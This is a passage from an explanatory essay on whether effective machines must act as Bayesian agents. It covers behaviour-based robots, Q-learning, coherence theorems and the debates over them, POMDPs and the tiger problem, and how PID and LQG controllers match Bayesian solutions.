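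Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio called such problems "representation-hungry" in *Doing without Representing?* (1994). One kind requires reasoning about things that are absent, non-existent or merely possible. Another requires responding in the same way to things that have little in common physically. For example, a burglar looking for valuables has to pick out a ring, a painting and a stamp, and no simple sensor responds to all of these and ignores everything else in the house. Clark and Toribio thought the behaviour-based robots proved little about cognition in general, because the robots' tasks were not representation-hungry.

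Brooks had two main answers. The first was that reasoning and language must be fairly simple once a creature can move about and sense its surroundings well. He based this on the pace of evolution. Single cells appeared roughly 3.5 billion years ago and the first fish about 550 million years ago, but people have had agriculture for only 19,000 years and writing for less than 5,000. The second was that symbols are useful only if they fit the robot's sensors and motors, so a designer has to build the lower layers first. *Intelligence without Representation*, a retrospective on his 1991 paper of that name, quotes the paper's related argument that human-level intelligence was still too poorly understood for anyone to divide it into the right parts.

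The argument from evolution is weak. How long natural selection took to produce an ability is a poor measure of how hard it will be to engineer, and the same dates fit the view that the invention of symbols sped everything up. Brooks considered this alternative and rejected it because mobile robots built around symbols performed worse than his own. That was a fair point about the robots of the 1980s, but it concerned moving around, where reflexes have the advantage.

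His laboratory also made some progress on getting robots to deal with things they could not currently sense. A robot called Toto recorded landmarks as it followed walls, using a small active process for each one, and could find its way back to a landmark beyond the range of its sensors. A behaviour-based robot can therefore deal with distant places, but Toto did so with a map, even if the map was spread over many processes. Allen's top layer had already taken a small step in this direction by tracking a heading and a distance travelled. The dispute is then more about which representations a robot needs, and who should design them, than about whether it needs any.

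Many roboticists settled on a mixture of reactive control and planning. One 1995 architecture had reactive skills at the bottom, a middle layer that switched sets of skills on and off, and a planner on top that reasoned about goals and resources.

### Feedback on the policy itself

Everything described so far has a structure that somebody designed, apart from the homeostat's random settings. Model-free reinforcement learning makes the same kind of correction as the homeostat, changing how a machine responds when the results are bad, but it keeps a record of how good each response has been. The standard example is Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989. The learner stores a number Q(s, a) for each state s and action a, which estimates the total reward that will follow if it takes that action now and the best actions afterwards. After each step, it applies this update:

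Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward it has just received, s′ is the state it has arrived in, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count less than immediate ones. The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves.

Suppose one of Grey Walter's tortoises had to learn to recharge instead of being wired to do it. Its battery is low, and it heads for the hutch. It hasn't tried this with a low battery before, so Q is 0. The trip gives a reward of −1. At the hutch, its best action is to plug in, which it has already learned to value at 10. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5, the bracket is −1 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 8, and the new estimate is 0 + 0.5 × 8 = 4. If the value at the hutch stays at 10, the next two trips raise the estimate to 6 and then 7, and further trips bring it closer to 8.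 Once this estimate is higher than those for the other actions, the tortoise heads for the hutch whenever its battery is low.

The bracket works like the error in a proportional controller. Each trip moves the estimate by a fixed fraction of the error, so the error halves every time. A controller's set point comes from outside, but the target here depends partly on the learner's own estimates of what comes later. This dependence spreads the value of recharging back to actions the tortoise takes well before it reaches the hutch.

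Watkins and Peter Dayan proved in 1992 that the estimates converge on the correct values if the learner keeps trying every action in every state and reduces α at a suitable rate. The proof assumes finitely many states, each containing everything relevant to what happens next. If two places give the tortoise the same sensor reading but the hutch lies in a different direction from each, a table based on the current reading has only one entry for both, and the tortoise will go the wrong way from at least one of them. Kirsh's objection therefore also applies to a reward-trained machine, unless the machine has some form of memory.

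A Q-learner still depends partly on utilities, because somebody has to supply the rewards. But like the model-free learner that ran the heater, it represents no probabilities, and it learns the values in its table rather than being given them.

### From video games to long tasks

A table is useless for a camera image, because the machine will hardly ever receive exactly the same image twice. Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues replaced the table with a neural network in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015). Their program learned 49 Atari video games from the screen images and the score, and on 29 of them it reached more than three quarters of a professional tester's score. It scored nothing in Montezuma's Revenge, where a player has to make a long series of correct moves before the first points arrive. (AlphaGo, the Go program that became famous soon afterwards, is a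 different case, because it used the rules of the game to search through future moves.)

More recent robots use a single network to turn camera images into movements. *A VLA That Learns From Experience* (Physical Intelligence, 2025) describes one that made espresso, folded laundry and assembled boxes. Its developers first trained it on demonstrations, then improved it with human corrections and its own successes and failures on the job, so reward was only part of its training. On some of the hardest tasks, the later training more than doubled the amount of work it finished in a given time and roughly halved its failures. The training also used a second network to predict how close the robot was to finishing, though no programmer wrote those predictions.

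Language agents can do much more of what Kirsh thought was out of reach for reflexes. Their developers train a large network to predict text, then reward it for results, such as writing code that passes a set of tests. They don't write in a probability for each possible cause of a bug or a utility for each possible outcome. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a 50% time horizon of "at least 16 hours". This means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person that long, not that it works for 16 hours without help. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current set of tasks, so the figure is only a lower bound.

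A machine can therefore do long and difficult work without anyone writing beliefs and utilities into it. This is stronger evidence than the thermostat, because a defender of the Bayesian view can no longer say that only easy tasks can be done this way. But it doesn't refute Kirsh's claim that such tasks require representations, since training may produce representations that no programmer supplied. An agent's notes can also represent beliefs explicitly, as when it writes that the fault is probably in the file reader, then later reads the note and checks the file reader first.

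The success of these agents also challenges Brooks's view. He wrote that typed input and output were no longer of interest because they have no grounding in the physical world, yet language agents learned mostly from text that people had written, much of it the product of human reasoning. The agents also lack the simplicity of his robots. An engineer can read the 44 gains of Kennaway's walker in a minute and change them one at a time. A large language model has billions of learned numbers that nobody chose individually, so looking inside it, which settled the matter for the thermostat, is a research project.

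## The case for Bayesian agents

The case for Bayesian agents rests mostly on mathematics, whereas the case for feedback rests on machines that work. The mathematical case relies in particular on coherence arguments, which are meant to show that an agent that doesn't act like a Bayesian does worse than it could. If these arguments are right, a language agent that does well although nobody wrote probabilities into it either has come to act like a Bayesian agent or could do better.

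### Degrees of belief

Richard Cox, an American physicist, asked in 1946 which rules degrees of belief have to follow. He assumed that a degree of belief is a single number, that the belief in "not A" depends only on the belief in A, and that the belief in "A and B" depends only on the belief in A and the belief in B given A. He also assumed that two ways of working out the same belief must agree. To combine A, B and C, for example, one can start with the first two or with the last two. If F is the function that combines two beliefs, it must satisfy this equation:

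F(F(x, y), z) = F(x, F(y, z))

If F is also smooth and increasing, the only solutions are multiplication and relabelled versions of it, in which different numbers stand for the same beliefs. This result and the assumption about "not A" together give the ordinary rules of probability, which imply Bayes' theorem.

A machine can hold a probability without storing the number itself. For example, a machine that stores odds of 1.5 to 1 that a window is open holds a probability of 1.5 / 2.5 = 0.6 in another notation.

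Critics most often dispute the first assumption. If every belief is a single number, a machine can always rank two propositions, so it can never be undecided whether an open window is more likely than a blown fuse. Joseph Halpern also showed in 1999 that the result can fail when there are only finitely many propositions. Even if all the assumptions hold, the theorem has no bearing on action because it involves no goals or outcomes, so a machine with perfect probabilities might never switch the heater on.

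The main premise of the Dutch book argument is that a degree of belief is a fair price for a bet. An agent that is 60 per cent sure of something will pay up to 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it is true, and will sell such a ticket for 60p or more. If an agent gives "the window is open" and "the window is shut" a probability of 0.6 each, a bookmaker can sell it a ticket on each for £1.20 altogether. Only one ticket pays out, so the agent loses 20p whether the window is open or shut. If the two probabilities added up to 0.8 instead, the bookmaker would buy both tickets from the agent for 80p and collect £1. An agent whose probabilities add up properly is safe from such guaranteed losses.

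A similar argument supports conditionalization, the rule for updating on evidence. In the example of the sunny morning, a falling reading had a probability of 0.2, and an open window had a probability of 0.6 given a fall. Suppose an agent has these probabilities but will move to only 0.4 when it sees a fall. A bookmaker who knows this can offer three deals, each of which the agent considers fair at the time:

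| Deal | Reading falls | Reading doesn't fall |
|---|---|---|
| Agent pays 4p for a ticket worth 20p if the reading falls | +16p | −4p |
| Agent pays 60p for a £1 ticket on an open window, with a refund if the reading doesn't fall | −60p, and it holds the ticket | 0 |
| After a fall, agent sells that ticket back for 40p | +40p, and the ticket is gone | 0 |
| Total | −4p | −4p |

Both versions are weak in assuming that the agent has a single fair price for each ticket. An agent might pay at most 40p for a ticket on either state of the window and ask at least 60p to sell one. Buying both tickets would cost it at most 80p for a certain £1, and selling both would bring in at least £1.20 against a certain payout of £1. The bookmaker therefore can't guarantee that the agent loses money, even though the agent has no single probability that the window is open.

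### Preferences

A money pump is the equivalent trap for preferences. Suppose someone prefers mushroom pizza to pineapple, onion to mushroom, and pineapple to onion, and will pay a cent to swap any pizza for one they like better. Starting with pineapple, they pay for mushroom, then for onion, then for pineapple again, and end up with the same pizza and three cents less. Yudkowsky notes in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* that this reasoning doesn't establish which topping is best. Any of the six possible rankings of the three toppings would prevent the cycle.

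John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that an agent's choices among lotteries maximise expected utility if and only if its preferences meet four conditions:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance of X to the same chance of Y when the alternative in both gambles is Z.
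- Continuity: roughly, no outcome is so good or so bad that a tiny chance of it outweighs everything else.

Money pumps are arguments for accepting these conditions. The pizza example supports only the rule against circular preferences, which is part of transitivity. The other conditions need separate money-pump arguments.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities in each lottery as given. In 1954, Leonard Savage derived both probabilities and utilities from an agent's choices among acts whose results depend on an unknown state of the world. Suppose an agent is indifferent between winning £10 if the window is open and winning £10 if a fair spinner lands on one of 60 chosen slots out of 100. Its choices then imply a probability of 0.6 that the window is open, although the agent never stated a number. Savage proved that if an agent's preferences meet his conditions, there is a unique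 probability distribution, and a utility function, for which the agent always prefers the act with the higher expected utility.

One of the conditions, the sure-thing principle, has drawn a lot of criticism. It requires an agent comparing two acts to ignore any state in which they have the same result. In Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in an unknown mixture. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". A Bayesian agent would make the first choice only if it expected fewer than 30 black balls, and the second only if it expected fewer than 30 yellow ones, but black and yellow balls total 60. The two pairs of bets differ only in what happens if the ball is yellow, which the principle says to ignore. Savage's defenders call this pattern a mistake, while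 his critics think it reasonable to avoid unknown odds.

Savage's representation theorem shows that we can describe an agent that meets all his conditions as if it had beliefs and utilities. It doesn't show how the agent makes its choices. Such an agent might follow a rule of thumb, and so might the person at the urn.

### Policies that nothing dominates

The complete class theorem, which Abraham Wald proved in the 1940s, applies to policies as a whole. One policy dominates another if it does at least as well in every state of the world and better in at least one. The heater example has two possible readings and two actions, which makes four policies. Using the utilities and probabilities from that example, their average results are:

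| Policy | Window open | Window shut |
|---|---|---|
| Always heat | 8 | 2 |
| Heat only after a falling reading | 4.8 | 9.2 |
| Never heat | 0 | 10 |
| Heat only after a steady reading | 3.2 | 2.8 |

Heating only after a steady reading is worse in both columns than heating only after a fall, so nobody should adopt it. None of the other three policies dominates another. By Wald's theorem, a policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some prior that gives every state a positive probability. Here, always heating is best if the prior probability of an open window is above 0.69, never heating is best if it is below 0.14, and heating only after a fall is best in between.

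At 19.5 degrees, the ordinary thermostat always heats, so in this room it acts like a Bayesian agent that, before taking a reading, was at least 69 per cent sure that a window was open. This comparison supports the claim about behaviour much better than the Dutch book argument does, because it applies to a machine with no beliefs for a bookmaker to exploit.

But escaping domination is a low standard. If the window is really open on one morning in five, always heating averages 3.2, compared with 8.0 for never heating and 8.3 for heating after a fall. The thermostat acts like a Bayesian agent with the wrong prior, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer the right prior. The theorem also starts from the table, so somebody must already have put a cold room, a stuffy room and the fuel bill on a single scale, which amounts to assuming completeness and transitivity.

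### Acting on what the sensors miss

The argument from hidden states is more practical, since it starts from what a machine has to remember. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) describes a robot that has to find its way around an office building. The robot sometimes turns too far, and it sometimes mistakes a T-junction for an L-junction. Like the Q-learning tortoise that got the same reading in two places, it needs some memory of what it has done and observed.

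The formal name for such a problem is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions and a reward for each action in each state. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a takes the world from state s to state s′, and O(s′, a, o) is the probability of observation o on arriving there. The agent keeps a belief state b, a probability for each possible state, and updates it after every step:

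b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / P(o | a, b)

The sum over every state s gives the predicted probability of s′ after the action. The rest of the formula applies Bayes' theorem to this prediction, multiplying by O to account for the new observation and dividing so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Kaelbling and colleagues describe a corridor of four squares, where the third is the goal and the other three look identical. A move succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise goes the wrong way. An agent that starts in an unknown square other than the goal gives a probability of a third to each of the first, second and fourth. If it moves east and doesn't see the goal, these probabilities become 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After another move east without seeing the goal, they are 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. The agent has made the same observation three times, but it is now fairly sure that it is at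 the east end and should turn back.

The belief state is a sufficient statistic for the past, which means that further detail about earlier actions and observations would give the agent no more information about the current state and would not help it get more reward. A machine that computes the belief state correctly and chooses the best action for it will therefore behave optimally. It also needs no separate rule for when to gather information. Asking for directions takes time but makes the belief state more certain, so the agent compares it with walking on as it would compare any two actions.

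For this to work, the agent needs correct values for T and O, and planning soon takes too much computation as problems grow. The result shows that a belief state is all the memory an agent needs to act optimally, but not that every optimal agent has one.

### The tiger problem

Kaelbling and colleagues also describe a problem small enough to solve completely. An agent stands in front of two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other. It gains 10 points if it opens the door to the prize and loses 100 if it opens the door to the tiger. It can instead listen, but it loses 1 point each time it does. When it listens, it hears the growl from the correct side 85 per cent of the time. After it opens a door, the game starts again with the tiger behind a random door.

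With no information, opening a door is worth (10 − 100) / 2 = −45 on average. After one growl from the left, the tiger is on the left with probability 0.85, and opening the right-hand door is worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. A second growl from the left raises the probability to 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²) = 0.97, which makes opening the right-hand door worth about +6.7. If the second growl came from the right instead, the probability would return to 0.5.

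Because opposite growls cancel, the belief state depends only on the lead, meaning how many more growls have come from one side than from the other:

| Lead | Probability that the tiger is on that side | Value of opening the other door |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −45 |
| 1 | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| 2 | 0.97 | +6.7 |
| 3 | 0.995 | +9.4 |

The best policy is to listen until one door leads by two growls, then open the other. This takes 2.7 growls on average and nets about 4.0 points per round. Waiting for a lead of three would net 5.2 points per round, but each round would take longer, so the average would drop from 1.08 to 0.98 points per step.

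A machine can follow this policy with a counter. It adds one for a growl from the left and subtracts one for a growl from the right. It opens the right-hand door at +2 and the left-hand door at −2, then returns to zero. Kaelbling and colleagues obtained such a machine automatically from the belief-state solution. They describe it as a finite-state controller that acts optimally with the least possible memory and no explicit representation of the belief state. It needs five states, two of which open a door.

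It is debatable whether the counter holds a belief. Each growl multiplies or divides the odds by 0.85 / 0.15, or about 5.7, so the count is proportional to the logarithm of the odds. On Cox's account, a relabelled probability is still a probability, so a defender of the Bayesian view can reasonably say the counter contains one. But a count of two means 0.97 only if the machine's hearing is 85 per cent accurate, and the machine doesn't store that figure. If its hearing falls to 65 per cent, a count of two means 0.78, and opening the door has an expected value of about −14.7. The best policy is now to wait for a count of five, as Kaelbling and colleagues found. As with the repaired window latch, an agent that calculates with the accuracy figure can adjust as soon as it gets the new one, but the counter will keep opening doors at two.

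The designer doesn't need Bayes' theorem to find the right threshold either. She could run the machine for a few thousand rounds at a lead of one, two and three, and keep the setting with the best score, though these trials would be dangerous with a real tiger.

### Whether incoherence has to cost anything

Writers on AI safety have often cited these theorems as proof that any agent that can't be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to follow a dominated strategy. Thornley (2023) replied in *There are no coherence theorems* that no theorem has this conclusion. The theorems of Savage and of von Neumann and Morgenstern don't mention dominated strategies. Cox's theorem and the Dutch book arguments don't constrain preferences. Wald's theorem does concern domination, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

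Thornley concentrates on completeness, which he argues isn't trivial, even though an agent that has to choose between two things will choose one of them. An agent can lack a preference in two ways. Somebody who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will take whichever pot gets an extra dollar. Somebody who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose when the egg comes with a dollar. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and an agent that has one doesn't have complete preferences.

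A money pump seems able to exploit such an agent. The agent trades the egg for the album, since it doesn't prefer either. Then it trades the album for the egg less a dollar, for the same reason, and has lost a dollar for nothing. Thornley's solution is for the agent never to choose anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Once it has given up the egg, it will refuse the egg less a dollar and keep the album. The agent never has to act against a preference, and no money pump for completeness can exploit it, provided that it knows in advance which trades are coming and can reason backwards from them.

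Some critics in the discussion under *There are no coherence theorems* thought the title unfair, since the theorems it lists are real and do concern coherence. Others made more substantial points, including that the policy only hides complete preferences. Once the agent has given up the egg for the album, it acts as if it values the album at least as much, and after enough choices an observer would see no gaps in its preferences. Thornley agreed that this would happen after a wide enough variety of decisions, but said it might take a very long time or never happen.

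Another critic compared the argument to pointing at a rock and saying that the complete class theorem doesn't apply to it because it has no preferences. The critic asked for an example of a powerful agent that steers the future, isn't dominated and still can't be viewed as Bayesian, with its actions spelt out. Thornley replied that a rock counts as indifferent to everything, so its preferences are complete, and that his agent can be as powerful as one likes. The first point does answer the rock comparison, but the critic was right to ask for a worked example, and the egg and the album are far from a machine that does anything useful.

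Thornley partly conceded the case for transitive preferences. A commenter built a money pump against an agent that prefers A to B and B to C but has a preferential gap between A and C. The pump works if the agent doesn't know which trades are coming. Thornley replied that he had become less sure that advanced machines would know this, so they might have reason to make their preferences transitive.

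Thornley is right about what the theorems prove, but his agent isn't very far from a Bayesian one. Under conditions like von Neumann and Morgenstern's, but without completeness, an agent's preferences can be represented by a set of utility functions, and it prefers one lottery to another only when all the functions agree. Such an agent still weighs outcomes by their probabilities, but it has no exchange rate between the egg and the album.

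### When any behaviour counts as coherent

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made an objection that is in a sense the opposite of Thornley's, which is that all behaviour is coherent if an agent's preferences can be about anything. According to AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence because the agent could have a utility function that rates that history above every other. For example, a robot that does nothing but twitch maximises expected utility perfectly if its utility function assigns 1 to the history in which it twitches at every moment and 0 to all others. So maximising some utility function doesn't show that a system pursues goals in any ordinary sense.

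We can defend the person who kept buying pizza in the same way. If they value the sequence of swaps and not the toppings, they got what they paid for. Thornley uses a similar example with ice cream, and concludes that we can't predict anything from a coherence argument until we specify what the preferences are about.

Others accept Shah's logic but not the lesson he draws from it. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls the argument technically sound but finds that it misses an important connection between coherence and pursuing goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, thinks coherence pushes agents towards consistently making certain outcomes more likely. An agent that doesn't maximise expected utility will do worse by its own standards in at least some situations, although those situations may never arise.

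In practice, training often determines which outcomes count. If developers reward a machine for its final score, giving up resources to go in circles lowers that score, so training will tend to remove the habit. A preference for going in circles would make the behaviour coherent, but training would still tend to remove it. The coherence arguments therefore have some force for machines that people train on results. But that force comes from the reward, and a system that nobody selects for results could keep twitching aimlessly.

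### A standard or a mechanism

In *Against strong bayesianism*, Ngo (2020) distinguishes weak from strong Bayesianism. The weak view holds that Bayesian methods are very often the right tool in statistics and machine learning. The strong view holds that they are the only correct way to draw conclusions from evidence, and that other methods work only to the extent that they resemble them. Ngo accepts that the methods are useful but rejects the idea that a perfect Bayesian is a useful model for thinking about people or advanced AI.

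Ngo's main argument uses Blockhead, an imaginary machine that is just an enormous lookup table. Suppose somebody has filled in the best action for every sequence of inputs that takes less than a million years to observe. For that million years, Blockhead will act like a perfect superintelligence. But studying it would be a poor way to learn about intelligence, because it doesn't reason at all. He thinks the ideal Bayesian is similar. It has to consider every possible universe to be sure that its hypotheses include the truth, and to update on new evidence it has to work out how each universe unfolds up to that point. This differs in kind from thinking, even if it gives the answers that perfect thinking would.

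Ngo also doubts that people reason better by trying to resemble an ideal Bayesian. In a dialogue he wrote, a character called Alice takes this advice literally and proposes to ignore old evidence, consider that an evil demon might be deceiving her, calculate her probabilities to many decimal places, and stop testing hypotheses by making predictions in advance. An ideal Bayesian would gain nothing from such predictions, because it can update just as well afterwards. Bob, who defends Bayesianism, tells her each time to use common sense. Ngo concludes that the advice relies mostly on common sense, and that good advice such as starting from base rates should be judged on its own merits.

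The usual reply is that Bayesian theory is a standard for judging methods, not a mechanism that agents must implement. Yudkowsky compares it to a law rather than a tool. He argues that even if people can't compute the Bayesian answer, the theory explains why their approximation works or fails. One of Ngo's readers compared the ideal reasoner to a Carnot engine, the theoretical heat engine with the highest possible efficiency. Writing thermodynamic equations on the casing won't improve a car's engine, but a good engine designer knows the Carnot limit. A reader of Kennaway's first post made a similar point about control, arguing that however one makes decisions, the results should be as close as possible to those of an ideal reasoner with the same information. The reader thought thermostats were consistent with Bayesian theory, just as catching a ball without knowing Newtonian mechanics is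 consistent with physics.

The tiger problem gives this reply some support. An engineer who tries different leads will find that a lead of two scores best, but she won't know whether another rule would do better. The belief-state calculation, which the counter works without, shows that no rule can average more than 1.08 points per step with the same hearing, so she can stop looking.

Another of Ngo's readers gave an example from a large company's spelling checker. Part of the program was in effect multiplying a prior by the strength of the evidence, but the code was old and nobody remembered this. The reader noticed that two exponents in the formula differed for no reason that made sense in Bayesian terms, which led to the discovery that the team had been testing the program partly on its own training data. Fixing that improved its performance considerably. This is only one person's recollection,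 and any statistician would have objected to the testing, but the Bayesian formula made the reader suspicious of a program that seemed to be working.

Ngo's argument is strong against anyone who wants to build an ideal Bayesian, or who expects a capable machine to look like one inside. It is weaker against using the ideal Bayesian as a limit on performance, because Blockhead would serve that purpose too. Nobody would copy Blockhead's table, but its score in the tiger game would be worth knowing. However, such a limit is available only when somebody can write down the states, probabilities and rewards, which is possible for the tiger game but hardly possible for a robot folding laundry.

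### Which claims the arguments support

None of these arguments shows that a machine must have beliefs and utilities as parts. Cox's theorem and the Dutch book argument come closest, since they concern degrees of belief, but they only constrain those degrees in a machine that already has them. Savage's theorem and Wald's don't restrict how the machine works inside. The result about belief states shows that a belief state would be enough, but the growl counter works without an explicit one.

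The claim that an effective machine must behave like a Bayesian agent has real support, mostly from Wald. If a designer can score every outcome and no other policy dominates the machine's, the machine acts as some Bayesian agent would. Savage reaches a similar conclusion from stronger assumptions about preferences, and the money pump argument supports some of those assumptions. The belief-state result is stronger than either because it starts from the true probabilities, so it identifies the best policy for the actual environment, not just for some prior. It is also the only one of these arguments that counts against the thermostat that always heats.

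None of the theorems requires designers to reason in a Bayesian way. Wald's theorem guarantees that a prior exists for any undominated policy, but an engineer who found the policy by trial and error doesn't need to know that prior. She would need the Bayesian calculation to prove that her machine can't be improved, or to find the new threshold without another few thousand rounds when the machine's hearing gets worse.

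## When a simple controller is the Bayesian solution

The growl counter in the tiger problem chooses the same actions as a full Bayesian calculation would, though it stores only one small number. In a large class of control problems, the best possible Bayesian agent also reduces to a short formula, one that an engineer might have found by tuning. For these problems, the Bayesian and feedback accounts may describe the same machine.

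### The linear-quadratic-Gaussian problem

Linear-quadratic-Gaussian control problems are named for their assumptions. The next state is a weighted sum of the present state, the control action and a random disturbance (linear). The controller minimizes a sum of squared errors and squared control effort (quadratic). Disturbances and sensor errors follow bell curves (Gaussian). Baltieri and Buckley (2020) describe the optimal solution as a Kalman filter, which estimates the hidden state, combined with a linear quadratic regulator, which chooses the action.

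Take a room with a poor thermometer and a unit that can both heat and cool. Let x be the number of degrees above the wanted temperature, u the change that the unit makes in one step, and y the reading:

next x = x + u + w

y = x + v

The disturbance w has a variance of 1 and the sensor error v has a variance of 2. Each step costs x² + 2u².

The Kalman filter applies Bayes' theorem to bell curves. Suppose that just before a reading, the belief state is a bell curve with a variance of 2. The theorem multiplies this curve by the probability of the reading at each possible temperature, and the product is another bell curve. The prediction and the reading are equally reliable here, so the new mean lies halfway between them and the variance drops to 1. In general, the filter moves its estimate by a fraction K of the surprise:

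estimate = prediction + K × (reading − prediction)

K = predicted variance / (predicted variance + sensor variance) = 2 / (2 + 2) = 0.5

Over the next step, the disturbance adds 1 to the variance, which brings it back to 2, so K stays at 0.5. A filter that starts with a variance of 10 has gains of 0.83, 0.57, 0.52 and then 0.50, so its gain soon reaches the same value.

To find the control gain, we first assume that the thermometer is perfect and guess that starting x degrees off target adds 2x² to the total cost from now on. The best action u then minimises 2u² + 2(x + u)², which gives u = −x/2. The cost is then x² for the present error, x²/2 for the effort and x²/2 for the remaining error. These add up to 2x², which confirms the guess.

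With the poor thermometer, the optimal agent applies the same gain of 0.5 to its estimate, as if the estimate were exact. This is the separation principle, and *Variational inference in agents, with connections to control theory and cognitive (neuro)science* (Baltieri, 2021) quotes Rudolf Kalman's 1960 statement of it. The principle holds because no action in this problem makes later estimates more accurate, so the agent has no reason to experiment. The noise variances determine the filter gain, and the cost function determines the control gain.

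The two gains match because the predicted variance and the cost factor both solve z² = z + 2. The variance solves it because the sensor noise is twice the disturbance, and the cost factor solves it because effort is weighted twice as heavily as error.

The whole agent now collapses into one line. Its last action was minus half its last estimate, so that estimate was −2u(t−1). The action then changed the temperature by u(t−1), which makes the prediction −u(t−1). Averaging the prediction with the new reading and multiplying by −0.5 gives:

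u(t) = 0.25·u(t−1) − 0.25·y(t)

Suppose the unit cooled the room by 1 degree in the last step and the thermometer now reads 3 degrees too warm. In the Bayesian description, the old estimate was 2 degrees too warm, so the prediction after cooling is 1. Combining this with the reading gives a new estimate of 2, so the unit should cool by 1 degree again. The formula gives the same action directly, as −0.25 − 0.75 = −1.

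This controller has an average loss of 3.0 per step, the lowest possible with this thermometer. Applying the gain of 0.5 to the raw reading raises the loss to 4.0. But an engineer who tuned a purely proportional controller by hand would find that a gain of about 0.29 brings the loss down to 3.09, so using past readings reduces the loss by about 3 per cent in this room.

### Whether the formula contains a belief

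Anyone who knows the problem can recover the agent's estimate by multiplying the output by −2. But the formula doesn't contain the uncertainty around that estimate. If the variances were 100 and 200 instead of 1 and 2, the optimal formula would be the same, even though the standard deviation of the belief would be 10 degrees instead of 1.

Even the estimate depends on facts that are not in the formula. With a worse thermometer, whose variance is 6, the best controller becomes u(t) = u(t−1)/3 − y(t)/6. The same controller is also best if the room keeps the old thermometer but energy becomes more expensive, so that effort costs 6u² instead of 2u². An output of −1 then corresponds to an estimate of 2 degrees too warm in the room with the worse thermometer and 3 degrees too warm in the room with more expensive energy. Someone who found the controller without knowing which room it came from could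 not work out its temperature estimate.

A longer program that stores an estimate, a prediction and the two gains separately could produce the same behaviour, so behaviour alone can't distinguish it from the one-line version. The longer program would represent the estimate explicitly, whereas the one-line version stores only its last output. It seems best to say that the one-line version behaves exactly as if it were a Bayesian agent but has no explicit belief.

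### PID controllers as Bayesian agents

A reader of Kennaway's first post in 2009 suggested that a PID controller would be Bayes-optimal for a linear, second-order system with constant coefficients, such as a mass whose acceleration the controller sets. The reader assumed a perfect sensor, white-noise disturbances (each moment's disturbance is independent of the last), and a cost equal to the squared error over an unlimited time. The reader also assumed that the agent expects the set point to wander at random, at a rate that itself wanders. The reader had not studied control theory and thought these conditions were sufficient but not necessary.

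The reader then argued that in such problems the linear controller already does all the information processing that matters. A Bayesian agent that took over halfway through would have no use for any record of the past beyond the controller's stored state and current inputs. Kennaway had pointed out that a cruise control doesn't detect new passengers. The reader replied that an optimal Bayesian agent for a fixed car wouldn't detect them either, because its prior gives no probability to the car changing.

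Kennaway, who had not yet digested the material a reader had pointed him to, replied in his follow-up that "Bayes!" is "merely a mysterious answer" unless somebody does the mathematics for the particular case. His demand was fair, because saying that some prior makes a controller optimal explains little without specifying the prior. The mathematics can be done for the cruise control on the hill.

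Suppose a designer makes the car estimate the hill explicitly. As before, p is the speed, r the set speed, o the throttle, k the effect of the throttle and d the effect of the hill. The machine compares the car's acceleration with what it expects from the throttle and its current estimate D of d, and corrects D at a rate g:

dD/dt = g(dp/dt − k·o − D)

This is the steady Kalman filter for a gradient that wanders at random while gusts buffet the car. The throttle then cancels the estimated hill and corrects the speed, with a gain h:

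o = h(r − p) − D/k

If the set speed is fixed and the car starts at that speed on a level road, substituting the second equation into the first and integrating gives:

o = (h + g/k)(r − p) + g·h∫(r − p)dt

This is a PI controller. With k = 0.1, g = 0.25 and h = 2.5, its two coefficients are 5 and 0.625, the same as in the cruise control that recovered its speed on the hill. That cruise control is therefore the exact Bayesian solution for a road of this kind if the speedometer is perfect and the goal is to minimize the squared speed error plus 16 times the squared acceleration from throttle and hill.

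The calculation also shows that the estimate D is held partly in the integral term and partly in the vehicle's speed. Four seconds after the start of the hill, D has reached 63 per cent of the true value, and cancelling that much of the hill takes 6.3 per cent of throttle. The integral term supplies 2.6 percentage points of this and the current speed error supplies the other 3.7, so more than half of the estimate is outside the controller. The 2009 reader had described this in general terms, saying that some of the agent's knowledge is in the integral and some is in the state of the system it has been controlling.

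Control theorists had known for decades that integral control is equivalent to inferring a constant hidden input. Baltieri reports finding this equivalence and then learning that it had been published in 1971. The 1971 result is more general because it also covers disturbances that change over time. Cancelling a constant disturbance takes one integration, cancelling a steadily growing one takes two, and so on.

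In 2019, Baltieri and Buckley derived the full PID controller a different way, using active inference, the theory in which a thermostat "predicts" its temperature. Their controller contains a simple linear model in which the controlled variable tends towards its target. The three gains correspond to precisions, or inverse variances, which determine how heavily the controller weighs a mismatch in the reading and in its rates of change. In *A Bayesian perspective on classical control* (2020), Baltieri developed this into a design framework whose terms correspond to properties engineers already want from a PID controller, such as a good response to disturbances and low sensitivity to sensor noise.

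The method is attractive in practice because a controller could tune its own gains by adjusting these precisions. However, Baltieri says it has had mixed results and needs more tests.

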